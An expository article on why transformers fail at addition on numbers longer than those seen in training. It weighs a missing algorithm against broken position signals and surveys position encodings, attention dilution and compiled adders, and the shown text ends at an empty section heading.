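# Telling a missing algorithm from a broken position index when transformers fail on longer problems

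## Why can a wrong answer on a longer problem have two causes?

Length generalization is the ability to perform correctly on inputs longer than any in the training data. Transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, are often poor at it, and researchers have long used whole-number addition to study this weakness. Accuracy can drop abruptly once inputs exceed the training length. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on sums of numbers with up to fifteen digits. The model then answered 94 percent of new sums within that range correctly, but only 0.1 percent of sums with sixteen or seventeen digits.

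A model that adds numbers of up to fifteen digits correctly but fails on longer ones could have either of two problems. It may never have learned a general method of addition, only one that happens to work up to fifteen digits. Or it may have learned a general method, but the part that finds the right digits stops working on longer numbers.

### How a transformer adds

A transformer takes in text as a row of tokens, the units produced by a tokenizer. Many experiments on addition make every digit its own token, so "826+357=" becomes eight tokens. Commercial models often use larger tokens. GPT-5's tokenizer, for example, cuts long numbers into groups of three digits (Bie, Dick and colleagues, *AI-rithmetic*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, a feed-forward network works on each vector separately,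 while attention carries information from one token's position to another's. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), a study of a small model for five-digit sums, notes that no other part of the network can move information this way, so anything in a sum that involves two digits at once has to go through attention.

Attention is a weighted lookup. In the formula of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, each place in the row has a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. To update one place, the model takes the dot product of its query with the key of every place j, divides by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, and converts the results into positive weights that add up to one:

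weight on token j = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ / √d)

The output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. If one key fits the query far better than the rest, the output is nearly a copy of that token's value. If two keys fit equally well, the output is the average of their values, which suits addition. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) found attention patterns in small addition models that link the two digits of a column and in effect add their vectors.

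The formula does not depend on the order of the tokens, so without another signal, 4826 and 6284 would be the same collection of four digits. A position encoding supplies that signal. Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each token's vector, based on the token's position in the sequence. They also tried training a separate vector for each position, which gave nearly identical results in translation, but kept the sines and cosines because these might extend to sequences longer than those in training. Researchers have since developed many other encodings. Some models have no position encoding and recover the order because each token can attend only to the tokens before it.

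Longer numbers change this arrangement. In "826+357=" the units digits, 6 and 7, are the third and seventh tokens, four tokens apart. In "4826+1357=" the same two digits are the fourth and ninth tokens, five tokens apart. A model trained only on three-digit sums has never had to find units digits at those positions or at that distance.

The model outputs the answer one token at a time, adding each digit to the end of the row before calculating the next. In ordinary notation it has to write the leading digit first, even though that digit can depend on every column to its right. For example, 4826 + 1174 is 6000, while 4826 + 1173 is 5999. Many experimenters therefore write numbers backwards, units first. In both orders the model also has to keep track of which column of the answer comes next, and that too depends on position.

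### Two jobs in each column

School addition lines the numbers up so that digits of equal place value form a column, then works from right to left. Here it is for the sum 4826 + 1357:

| | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 4 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Second number | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Incoming carry | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Column total | 6 | 11 | 8 | 13 |
| Answer digit | 6 | 1 | 8 | 3 |

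When people add on paper, they line up matching digits in columns. A transformer gets only a row of tokens, so it has to find the two digits that belong together before it can combine them with the incoming carry. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, divide the task into these two steps and consider finding the digits harder, because the combining step has a finite set of possible inputs. Ten digits, ten digits and a carry of 0 or 1 make 200 cases, and *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) observes that a full set of two-digit sums already covers all of them. A longer sum adds no new cases, but the model has to look for digits in new places. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, likewise suppose that working out a digit's column is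 harder than the addition itself.

However, a model that has seen all 200 cases may not have combined them into one table that it uses for every column. It may have learned position-specific rules, with one set for the units, another for the tens and another for the hundreds. It would then have no rules for the thousands. The small model in *Understanding Addition in Transformers* learned its answer digits semi-independently, with what looked like a separate stream of computation for each.

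Still, different parts of a network can do the two jobs. Kruthoff trained two-layer models on three-digit sums until they made no mistakes, then disabled the last feed-forward block. Answer digits that needed no carry were still right at least 89 percent of the time, while those that needed one were right at most 14 percent of the time. Nearly all the wrong digits in the second group were one too low. The models still found and added the correct digits but usually failed to add the carried 1. But deciding that a carry was due involved an attention head that brought in information from the neighbouring column, so carrying also depends on lookup. Kruthoff says in a footnote that "algorithm" is strictly the wrong word for what these models do, because it does not extend to longer sums without further training. Whether that is a reason to avoid the word depends on which of the two jobs fails.

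### The two explanations as counterfactuals

A model has a missing algorithm if it has no procedure that would solve longer problems even if it located every digit correctly. It has a broken position index if it has such a procedure, but the signal it uses to locate digits fails at positions or distances it wasn't trained on.

Suppose a model gets a longer sum wrong, but would have got it right if the part of the network that combines digits had received the correct ones for every column, including those that decide the incoming carry. The position index is then at fault. If the answer would still have been wrong, the algorithm is missing. A model can also have both faults, in which case fixing the index alone would leave the answers wrong.

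A position index can be broken even when it works exactly as it did in training. Suppose a model has learned to pair each digit of the first number with the token four places further on, which is always the correct partner in three-digit sums. In 4826 + 1357, this rule pairs 6 with 5, 2 with 3 and 8 with 1, and leaves the 4 and the 7 without partners. If the model then adds and carries correctly, it gets 49617, which is 48260 + 1357. This counts as a broken position index because the model would have reached the right answer if it had paired the right digits.

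Results at the trained lengths cannot show which fault a model has, because neither fault affects them. Barman and colleagues connect this problem with a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. In the puzzle, "quus" is an operation that gives x + y when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their answers fit quus as well as they fit plus. Similarly, perfect results on three-digit sums fit any function that agrees with addition for numbers up to 999.

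In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) treat a test on longer sums as an indication of whether a model has learned the correct underlying algorithm. That seems fair when the model succeeds, although Barman and colleagues would object that no finite run of successes determines which rule the model is following. But a failure doesn't show that the algorithm is missing, because longer numbers test what Barman and colleagues call "two things at once": whether the model can represent the longer numerals, and whether it can apply the procedure to them.

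### Wrong answers to 4826 + 1357

Suppose a model trained on three-digit sums is given 4826 + 1357, which equals 6183. If the model lines up the digits correctly but drops the carries, it keeps only the last digit of each column's total (4 + 1, 8 + 3, 2 + 5 and 6 + 7) and outputs 5173. If it carries correctly but shifts the second number one column to the left, it computes 4826 + 13570 and outputs 18396. In this example, 5173 looks like a fault in the procedure and 18396 like a fault in the index.

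The answer 18396 is fairly good evidence of a broken position index. To reach it, a model has to add 8 and 5 and carry the one, so it combined the digits correctly but used the wrong ones. The answer 5173 is weaker evidence of a missing algorithm than it looks. A carry comes from the neighbouring column, so even a model that can carry correctly would drop its carries if it could no longer find that column.

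Other wrong answers fit either cause. Suppose a model trained on three-digit addition is given two numbers ending in 826 and 357, with thousands digits 4 and 1, and answers 1183 instead of 6183. The model may have no way of adding a fourth pair of digits. In three-digit training, any fourth digit in an answer is a carried 1, so the model may have learned only to put that 1 in front of 183. Or it may have a general procedure but fail to look up the thousands digits, so that it writes only the carried 1. Given the 4 and the 1, a model with the general procedure would output 6183, while a model without it would still output 1183.

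Another example is 6173, where only the tens digit is wrong. The model may have no reliable rule for adding a carry to 2 + 5, or it may have the rule but have looked for the carry one column too far to the left, where 2 + 5 = 7 leaves nothing to carry. A missing final digit, a repeated digit or an answer that breaks off early can similarly result from either a missing rule or looking in the wrong position.

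Most studies score answers only by exact match, which requires every digit to be right. Barman and colleagues had good reason to choose this measure, since scores for single digits can hide errors that occur together. But 5173, 18396, 1183 and 6173 all score zero, although 1183 and 6173 have three correct digits out of four and 18396 has none. On long random sums, where nearly every problem contains a carry, a model that dropped all carries and a model that shifted every second number would both score close to zero.

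### The failure on addition

Neural networks had trouble with addition long before the transformer. In a 1985 report, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams called addition the one problem they had found that reliably left their system stuck in a poor solution. The report made backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, widely known. *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (Nogueira, Jiang and Lin, 2021) cites their remark and became an early reference for the failure in transformers.

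One study trained T5, a pretrained language model, on questions such as "What is 52 plus 148?" with the numbers written in several ways. With 1,000 training examples in ordinary notation, a version with 220 million parameters scored zero on sums of five digits or more. When each digit was labeled with its power of ten, so that 32 became "3 10e1 2 10e0", the same model scored close to 100 percent on sums of up to fifteen digits. Because the labels give each digit's column, this result suggested that position was a large part of the difficulty.

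The labels helped much less at untrained lengths. Even a three-billion-parameter model scored zero on twenty-digit sums after training on up to fifteen digits. When models were trained on up to fifty digits and tested on sixty, the three-billion-parameter model scored 98.8 percent and a 770-million-parameter model scored 44.2 percent. Nogueira and colleagues concluded that models "cannot seem to learn addition rules that are independent of the length" of the training numbers. The 98.8 percent score is some evidence against so general a conclusion, though sixty digits is only a fifth more than fifty.

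One of the wrong answers they print makes the conclusion even harder to accept. A model trained on up to thirty digits was working on a sixty-digit sum. It produced the labels from 10e60 down to 10e38 in order, jumped to 10e27, skipping ten columns, and then continued without error to 10e0. The model lost track of the column, regardless of how it handled the digits. Sums of thirty-digit numbers also never need a label above 10e30, so half the labels in the test were new to the model. Because the experiment changed the position signal along with the length of the numbers, a score of zero cannot show that the model lacked the rule for adding.

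Later studies found the same failure, and some then partly overcame it. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) reports no model that could handle more digits than it was trained on. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues found performance no better than chance on plain sums five or more tokens longer than those in training. In 2024, Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained models on numbers of up to 40 digits and got more than 98 percent accuracy at 100 digits in their best run. Other runs of the same recipe, with different random starting weights, did far worse. McLeish and colleagues trained on up to 20 digits and got up to 99 percent accuracy at 100, using a position encoding that restarts its count at each number.

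Commercial models have also failed on longer problems. Bie and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others, all since superseded, on sums of up to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100 percent as the numbers grew, except where the model could run code, and many of the errors looked like shifted numbers or wrong carries. The length of the longest sums in these models' training data is not public, so these may not strictly be failures of length generalization.

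### What depends on the diagnosis

The two faults need different repairs. A broken position index needs a better position signal, and more practice in carrying would not help. For a missing algorithm, a better signal is not enough, and the training has to make a general procedure easier to learn. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues tried both kinds of repair. They put the same letter before digits in the same column (index hints), so that 54 + 37 became "a5b4 + a3b7", and they reversed the answer so that the model works out each carry before it needs it. With the letters in place, models handled longer random sums with the answer in either order. But when a carry ran through every column, models trained on ordinary data handled longer sums only if the answer was also reversed, which suggests that the letters helped models find matching digits but were not enough for carrying.

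What a researcher can conclude about a model also depends on the cause of its errors. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that a child who understands addition does not occasionally get 2 + 2 wrong, and that a model which makes such errors is "completely failing to understand addition". That follows only if every such error comes from a missing rule. A bookkeeper who can add perfectly well will still get a wrong total after entering a correct figure one column too far to the left. *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (Shen, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) attributes much of the same sort of failure to the way models rely on positional information, which is a far milder judgment. But if a model has separate rules for three columns and none for a fourth, saying that it can add but loses its place credits it with a procedure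 it does not have.

Researchers do not know where in the network the model's arithmetic routine is, or whether it exists, so they cannot simply give it the right digits and see whether it succeeds. They use indirect tests instead. Some tests need only the model's answers. Researchers plot accuracy against length, sort wrong answers by type, move or pad problems without changing the numbers, and set copying tasks that require lookup but no arithmetic. Other tests examine the network's internal vectors. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on these vectors, tests whether they still contain the column of each digit. Activation patching replaces a vector in one run with the corresponding vector from another, and comes closest to supplying the right digits. The remaining methods alter the model, either by training it a little more on longer sums or by changing its position encoding, and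 a model that succeeds after such a change may have learned its procedure only then.

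## How do position signals break beyond the trained length?

A position signal can break in several ways, and which one is likely depends on the model's position encoding. Suppose a model trained to add numbers of up to 20 digits is given two 30-digit numbers. With one token per digit, a sum written as a+b=c grows from 62 tokens (20 for each number, plus the two signs) to 92. The longer sum uses positions that never occurred in training, its matching digits are further apart, and every lookup covers more tokens.

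### Untrained position vectors

Some transformers use learned absolute embeddings, a separate trained vector for each position number. Training adjusts each number in the network according to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that number would alter the error. If the training inputs are 62 tokens long, the vector for position 70 is never used, so its gradient is zero at every step and training gives it no information about position 70. The vector keeps its random starting value, or shrinks if training includes weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero.

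In the 30-digit sum, both operands and the equals sign fit into positions 1 to 62, which all have trained vectors. The answer starts at position 63, and positions from there on have no trained vectors, so the model has to look up digits without a usable signal for which column it is writing.

Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, measured this fault on a task without arithmetic. The input is a row of random tokens from a vocabulary of 20, and the model has to output the token a fixed number of places, K, before the last one. Only its position identifies the right token. They trained a model with one layer, a single attention head and no feed-forward network on rows of 8 to 16 tokens, then tested it on rows of up to 48. With learned absolute embeddings and K = 1, its accuracy was 1.00 at the trained lengths and about 0.07 beyond them,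 compared with 0.05 for guessing.

On longer rows, the head stayed fixed on a position inside the trained range instead of spreading its attention evenly. With K = 2 and strong weight decay, that position averaged 12.7, counting from zero. The target in the longest training rows, which had 16 tokens, was at position 13, so the head was still reading the place that had been right for those rows. Without weight decay, the position was lower and varied more between runs, but accuracy was no better.

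Singh and colleagues also tried three repairs that need no retraining. They stretched the table of trained vectors over the longer row, gave every new position the last trained vector, and rescaled the position numbers to fit the trained range. Accuracy stayed at 0.05 to 0.06. Rescaling fails because it changes the distance the head relies on. When a 48-token row is squeezed into 16 positions, the token two places back is only two thirds of a position away. After the lookup, the head only has to copy a token, which it does perfectly at trained lengths. A repair to the index can therefore fail even when only the index is at fault, so its failure is not evidence of a missing algorithm.

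The same fault appeared in a larger model with two layers, four heads per layer and feed-forward networks. At every position, the model had to output the token three places earlier. With absolute embeddings it scored 0.66 on rows of 24 tokens, 0.51 on 32 and 0.37 on 48, close to the share of each row covered by the 16 trained positions (two thirds, a half and a third). It was still right at positions whose vectors had been trained, and close to guessing at the rest.

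Han, Chai and Wang (2026) prove a version of this result in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* for an idealized head that selects by position alone. When the target is one of several untrained positions, such a head selects it no more often than chance. The proof does not quite cover the 30-digit sum, because the operand digits there have trained vectors and only the answer's positions lack them.

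### Rotary encoding and the distances in a sum

Many current language models use rotary encoding (RoPE), which has no table of vectors to run out of. It takes the entries of each query and key two at a time and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. It turns the query's arrow by an angle tθ, where t is the query's position, and the key's arrow by sθ, where s is the key's position. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. If that angle was ψ before the turning, it is ψ + (t − s)θ afterwards. Adding up all the pairs gives

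score = Σⱼ rⱼ cos((t − s)θⱼ + ψⱼ)

where rⱼ is the product of the two lengths in pair j. The positions appear only as the difference t − s, so moving the whole input along by 50 tokens leaves every score unchanged.

A head can use this to attend to a token at a fixed distance. To attend two places back, it needs ψⱼ to equal −2θⱼ in every pair, so that every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at distance 2. Singh and colleagues found nearly this arrangement in their trained rotary heads. For K = 2 and K = 3, the average query had cosine similarities of 0.83 and 0.87 with the average key rotated by the required distance, but only 0.07 and −0.40 with the unrotated key.

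Such a rule does not depend on the length of the row. The head's attention peaked on the right token in every run and at every length. With K = 2, accuracy stayed at 1.00 up to 48 tokens, and the two-layer model also scored 1.00 at 48 tokens. With K = 1, accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.83 at 48 tokens, even though attention still peaked on the right token.

Addition has no such fixed distance. The model predicts each answer digit from the token just before it. When the operands and the answer each have n digits, the model predicts answer digit k, counting from the left, at token 2n + 1 + k. The matching digits of the first and second numbers are at tokens k and n + 1 + k, so they are 2n + 1 and n tokens back.

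| Digits in each number | Distance to the first number's digit | Distance to the second number's digit | Longest distance in any lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| 20 | 41 | 20 | 60 |
| 30 | 61 | 30 | 90 |

Every column in a sum uses the same two distances, but both change with the length of the numbers. If the answer has an extra leading digit, both distances grow by one. Writing only the answer backwards puts the second number's digits 1, 3, 5 and so on tokens back at any length, but the distances to the first number's digits still depend on that length.

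An attention head that kept using the token distances that work for 20-digit numbers would read the wrong digits in 30-digit numbers. For the first answer digit, it would look back 41 tokens from the equals sign to the 21st digit of the first number, and 20 tokens to the 11th digit of the second.

A model trained on every length from 1 to 20 cannot rely on one pair of distances, so it needs a way to choose among twenty pairs. Singh and colleagues found that a rotary head can make this kind of choice. In one of their tests, the last token in the row determined whether the head had to attend one place back or three, and a single head scored 1.00 at the trained lengths. But that head had trained on both distances, whereas the 30-digit sum needs a pair that the model has never had to choose.

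Han and colleagues prove a related limit for relative encodings, where position affects the attention score only through distance. If the score of a single position-only head has one highest peak, the head can find tokens at a fixed distance in inputs of any length, but it cannot follow a distance that grows with the input. They note that the theorem does not cover addition, because the targets in addition depend on what the tokens are. A model with several layers might work out the new distance from the positions of the plus and equals signs. The theorem therefore shows only that a single rotary head will not adjust to the new distance by itself, and it leaves open whether rotary models can learn to add at any length.

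### Unseen angles

Many tokens in a 20-digit sum already lie 30 apart, but they are never a matching pair. A rotary model can fail at such a distance even when all the rotation angles occurred in training. In *Distance generalization in transformers*, Nevermann and Gros (2026) kept the input length fixed, changed only the distance between a token and its copy, and found that rotary encoding did worse than two alternatives.

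The distance of 61 is new in a stronger sense, because no lookup in a 20-digit sum reaches back more than 60 tokens. The angles in the formula can then take values that never occurred in training. How far they stray depends on how fast each pair turns. A head with 64 entries has 32 pairs, and with the usual base of 10,000, pair j turns by

θⱼ = 10,000^(−2j/64) radians per token, for j = 0 to 31.

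Pair 0, the fastest, completes a turn in 2π tokens, or about 6.3. Pair 6 takes about 35 tokens, pair 7 about 47, and the slowest pair about 47,000. By distance 40, seven pairs have completed a turn and 25 have not. By distance 60, the number that have not is still 24.

Pairs that have completed a full turn cause little trouble because their angles repeat, so new positions bring nothing unfamiliar, as *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models from a Distributional Perspective* (2024) points out. For the rest, the trained distances cover only part of the circle. *Beyond Real* (2025) notes that ordinary rotary encoding must train over a full period for its sines and cosines to take all their values. Pair 16, for example, has turned 34 degrees by distance 60 but reaches 52 degrees by distance 90. But an unseen angle may do little harm. The slowest pair turns less than one degree over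 all 90 tokens, so its contribution hardly changes.

When a model with RoPE compares a query with a key, position affects the score only through the distance between them, so only a new distance can produce a new score. *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs* (2026) instead attributes the damage to the large angles that single tokens reach at high positions. That explanation cannot be right as it stands, because those angles cancel in the comparison.

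Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, gave an early and influential version of the unseen-angle account. They studied LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta had trained on inputs of 2,048 tokens. The seven-billion-parameter model had a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) of 7.2 at that length and over 1,000 at twice the length. They argue that a sum of many cosines can fit almost any curve, so the attention scores can stay small at every trained distance and become very large just beyond. To illustrate this, they fitted such a sum to random points. The curve stayed roughly between −1 and 1 over the trained distances and exceeded 8,000 outside them.

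That curve would explain an oddity in LLaMA's behaviour, though it was not measured on LLaMA. The model got a question at position 3,000 wrong even when the evidence was at position 2,900, and a distance of 100 tokens is common in training. But the same query also gets a score for every token more than 2,048 places back, and one enormous score among them is enough to take nearly all the attention weight. In a long sum, a digit at an unfamiliar distance could likewise take attention away from one at a familiar distance.

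To fix the fault, Chen and colleagues used position interpolation, which multiplies every position by the ratio of the trained length to the new length so that no distance exceeds the trained range. Without further training, this reduced perplexity at 8,192 tokens from over 1,000 to below 20, and after 1,000 training steps it was 6.95. The drop before further training is good evidence that unseen distances caused most of the damage on ordinary text.

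Interpolation also moves neighbouring tokens closer together, which creates in-between angles that the model did not see in training. If the positions in a 30-digit sum are scaled by two thirds, the matching digits would be 20 and 40.7 steps back, almost exactly where they are in a 20-digit sum. But the digits beside them would be only two thirds of a step away, instead of a full step. A head whose attention peak was just narrow enough for 20-digit sums might then mix up neighbouring columns.

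### Irrelevant tokens at new distances

Distant tokens can interfere even when attention scores don't explode. In *TRA*, Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) consider encodings that add a learned distance term to a content-based score. Training fits this term only to the distances seen in training, so at a new distance it may add weight to a token that the content score had nearly ruled out.

*LeRoPE* (2026) describes a clear case of this failure in a language model with trainable rotary frequencies. The contribution of the model's dominant group of frequencies to attention scores followed a wave about 2.2 times as long as the training inputs. The trained range fell within the negative half of that wave, so these frequencies lowered the scores of distant tokens or left them unchanged within that range, but raised them beyond it.

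Opper and colleagues propose a remedy called threshold relative attention, which removes every token whose content score is not positive and counts distance only among the tokens that remain. They trained small four-layer models to copy rows of up to 50 tokens. With the new method, the model correctly copied 98 percent of rows of 200 to 300 tokens. Models with absolute, rotary, ordinary relative or no position encoding correctly copied no rows longer than 100 tokens.

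This result fits their account but does not rule out another explanation, because the method also favours recent tokens. A comparison model with a similar preference for recent tokens, but with ordinary distances, copied 98 percent of rows of 50 to 100 tokens but only 4 percent of rows of 200 to 300. So the preference helped, but it was not enough at the longest lengths. None of these tests involved addition, where removing irrelevant digits would be harder because the same digit can be relevant in one column and irrelevant in the next.

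### Attention dilution

A head can also keep its peak on the right token and still lose the information it needs. Because the weights add up to one, every extra token takes a share. If the right token scores Δ higher than each of the other N − 1 tokens, its weight is

1 / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−Δ))

Suppose the right token's attention score exceeds every other token's by Δ = 5. When the model predicts the last digit of the answer to a 20-digit sum, it attends over 61 tokens, and the right one gets 71 percent of the weight. That share falls to 62 percent among 91 tokens in a 30-digit sum, and to 33 percent among 301 tokens in a 100-digit sum. This loss of weight, called attention dilution, means that other tokens' values make up more of the output.

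*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that dilution is unavoidable when the scores stay within fixed bounds. According to *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025), the gap Δ has to grow with the logarithm of the input length to keep a constant share of the weight on the right tokens.

Dilution accounts for the drop from 1.00 to 0.83 in the rotary model of Singh and colleagues. They derive a law of the same form for a row of L tokens:

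weight on the target = 1 / (1 + (L − 1)r̄)

Here r̄ is the average strength of a competing token relative to the target. If r̄ hardly changes with length, one divided by the weight should rise linearly with length, and a straight line accounted for 91 to 94 percent of the measured variation. For K = 1, the fitted line gives a weight of about 0.87 at 16 tokens and 0.54 at 48.

However, a lower weight on the target does not always reduce accuracy. With K = 2, the weight fell from 0.83 to 0.69 between 16 and 48 tokens, but accuracy did not drop. Dividing the same width among four heads instead of one lowered the weight to 0.30 at 48 tokens, because each head had fewer rotary pairs to form a sharp peak. Dilution was also worse with a relative encoding that assigns one shared value to all far distances, and accuracy with that encoding fell from 1.00 to 0.44.

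Singh and colleagues suggest that dilution could also explain why large rotary models get worse beyond their training length. It probably contributes, but a gradual loss of weight does not easily explain why perplexity rises from 7.2 to over 1,000 when the input doubles.

### Models without a position encoding

A transformer with no explicit position encoding (NoPE) has no untrained position vectors or unseen angles. Opper and colleagues describe one way it could still track position. An attention head spreads its attention evenly over the tokens so far, and only an anchor token, such as the first in the sequence, contributes a signal. At position t, the head's output contains 1/t of that signal, which the model can use to identify the position.

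The signal from such a counter changes less with each successive position. It changes by 0.009 between positions 10 and 11, but by about 0.0001 between positions 91 and 92, at the end of a 30-digit sum. Neighbouring columns therefore become harder to tell apart as the numbers get longer.

*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) ranked models across ten tasks and found that those with no positional encoding (NoPE) generalized to longer inputs better than those with explicit encodings. NoPE still did poorly in a copying test by Opper and colleagues. It correctly copied 12 percent of rows of 50 to 100 tokens, compared with 4 percent for rotary embeddings and none for absolute embeddings, and it copied no rows longer than 100 tokens correctly. On a task that required recalling the most recently stored bit, NoPE's accuracy fell to 0.15 percent when the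 test rows contained many more stored bits than the training rows. Opper and colleagues suspect that too many possible anchors close together disrupted the count.

*Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that dilution and unseen angles are different faults. Wang and colleagues compared two language models of 1.1 billion parameters trained on inputs of 2,048 tokens, one with rotary position encoding and one with no position encoding (NoPE). Both failed at 4,096 tokens, and in both, attention began to spread over more tokens at about the length where perplexity started to climb. The researchers then multiplied all the attention scores by 1.2, which concentrates the attention weights. On a collection of books, this reduced the NoPE model's perplexity at 4,096 tokens from 327 to 16, close to its value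 at the trained length. No multiplier they tried extended the rotary model's range, but adjusting its rotary angles did.

Spread-out attention therefore had different causes in the two models, so seeing it in a failing model is not enough to identify the fault. The multiplier that the NoPE model needed rose by 0.3 with each doubling of length, from 1.2 at twice the trained length to 1.5 at four times and 1.8 at eight times, which is consistent with a logarithmic rule. But even with the multiplier of 1.8, perplexity at eight times the trained length was 199, so sharper attention only postponed the failure.

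### What each fault would look like in a longer sum

If a model has a working procedure for addition, these faults should leave different traces on a 30-digit sum:

| Fault | Where attention should go | What the answer should look like |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained absolute embeddings | To fixed positions that were right in training | Failure as soon as the answer reaches untrained positions |
| Matching distances left over from shorter sums | Firmly to the wrong digits | Correct sums of digits from the wrong columns |
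| Unseen rotary angles | To tokens more than 60 places back, relevant or not | Errors that start just past the trained distances and do not fit any one shift |
| Attention dilution | Mostly to the right digits, but with less and less weight | Scattered wrong digits that become more common with length |
| Weak counting signal in NoPE | To the right digit and its neighbours | Skipped, repeated or swapped neighbouring digits |

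A rotary model can have three of these faults at once, because a longer sum changes the matching distances, introduces new angles and adds competing tokens. Its errors may then not match any single row of the table.

Failures caused by untrained absolute embeddings are also hard to tell from those caused by a missing algorithm. A model that learned a separate rule for each of 20 columns would also fail at the 21st, and it too might keep applying whatever was right for the longest training sums.

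## Can a learned procedure always be separated from its position index?

Both explanations assume that one part of a model finds the digits and another part combines them. *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) describes addition as two steps of this kind. To write answer digit i, a model has to find a list of positions, σ(i), that covers the column's two digits and all the digits that decide its incoming carry. It then applies a function to the digits at those positions. A model with a broken position index gets σ(i) wrong, while a model missing the algorithm gets the function wrong. But a trained model might not use the same function for every column, and it might not keep the function and the list in separate parts of the network.

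### A compiled adder

The procedure and the position index are separate in at least one transformer, because its designers wrote it that way. In *ALTA*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) introduced a programming language and a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights without training. Their addition program uses three marks that start at the units place, one on a digit of each number and one where the next answer digit goes. At each step, attention heads read the two marked digits. The feed-forward network adds them to the carry, writes the last digit of the total and keeps the new carry. Every token then copies the marks of the token to its right, which moves each mark one place to the left.

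In 4826 + 1357, the marks start on the 6 and the 7, so the program writes 3 and carries 1. The marks then move to the 2 and the 5, which make 8 with the carry, and so on. The marks and the heads that move and read them are the position index, and the rules in the feed-forward network are the procedure. None of those rules refers to a particular column. The marks move only one token at a time, so a longer sum contains no new distances for the program to handle.

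Shaw and colleagues tested the compiled transformer on a sample of sums with 1 to 50 digits, and it got every one right. They also considered a reduced program that keeps only the parts used in sums of up to three digits, and report that it still works at any length. So sums of up to three digits contain enough information to specify the whole procedure, at least for this program.

The program needs one layer per digit plus two more, so a 50-digit sum requires 52 layers. A 12-layer transformer would run out of layers after ten digits, even if its rules and position marks were both correct.

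### Planting a known fault

The designers know what every part of this adder does, so they could imitate a failure on longer sums by damaging one part and know exactly what was wrong. In one version, they could stop the mark on the second number from moving after the twentieth column. A second version could have working marks but no rules for adding beyond that column. Both versions would add 20-digit numbers perfectly and fail on 30-digit ones, the first because of a broken index and the second because of a missing algorithm.

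Researchers could then apply their usual diagnostics to both versions without knowing which was which. If a method could not distinguish them, researchers should have little trust in its results on a trained model. Success would be weaker evidence that the method works on trained models, because compiled models are much tidier. Shaw and colleagues warn that the properties of compiled models may not carry over to trained ones.

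No published study appears to have done this with an adder. Shaw and colleagues did something close to it with parity, the task of deciding whether a row of zeros and ones contains an even or odd number of ones. They wrote two kinds of program. A sequential program goes along the row and flips its answer at every one, and it comes in a version with absolute positions and a version with relative positions. A counting program adds up the ones and looks up whether the total is even or odd. For each program, the researchers trained the feed-forward network to imitate every step on rows of up to 20 digits and compiled the rest of the transformer. All three models were perfect on rows of that length. On longer rows, where guessing scores about 50 percent, they differed:

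| Program | What rows of up to 20 digits leave untrained | Accuracy on rows of more than 20 digits | Accuracy on rows with more than 20 ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, relative positions | Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Sequential, absolute positions | Positions beyond the trained range | 52% | 51% |
| Counting | Rules for totals above 20 | 78% | 50% |

The sequential program with absolute positions has a broken index, and the counting program has missing rules. Varying the length of the row separately from the number of ones distinguishes them, because the counting program can still handle a long row that contains few ones. Shaw and colleagues also trained transformers on questions and answers alone. Those with relative positions behaved like the counting program, getting some longer rows right but only when the number of ones was within the trained range. The sequential program would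 have worked at any length, but training did not find it, so the existence of a clean solution like the compiled adder is weak evidence of what a trained model has learned.

Other researchers have built models with known contents to test methods of analysis. *Tracr* (2023) is an earlier compiler for this purpose, and Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, collected 121 programs for it. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 more realistic transformers, trained to contain known circuits (parts of a network that together perform a calculation), and compares five methods for finding them. These collections test whether a method can find a working circuit, not whether it can identify which part of a failing model is at fault.

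In *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures*, Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (2026) planted faults and built a collection of 5,556 labelled training runs, along with a tool that names the faulty component, such as the position encoding. In a test with 21 developers, they chose the right repair 83 percent of the time with the tool and 57 percent without it. But the planted faults imitate programming mistakes, and the tool finds them from measurements taken during training. A model that fails only on longer sums may have trained without any such mistake.

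### Different methods for different digits

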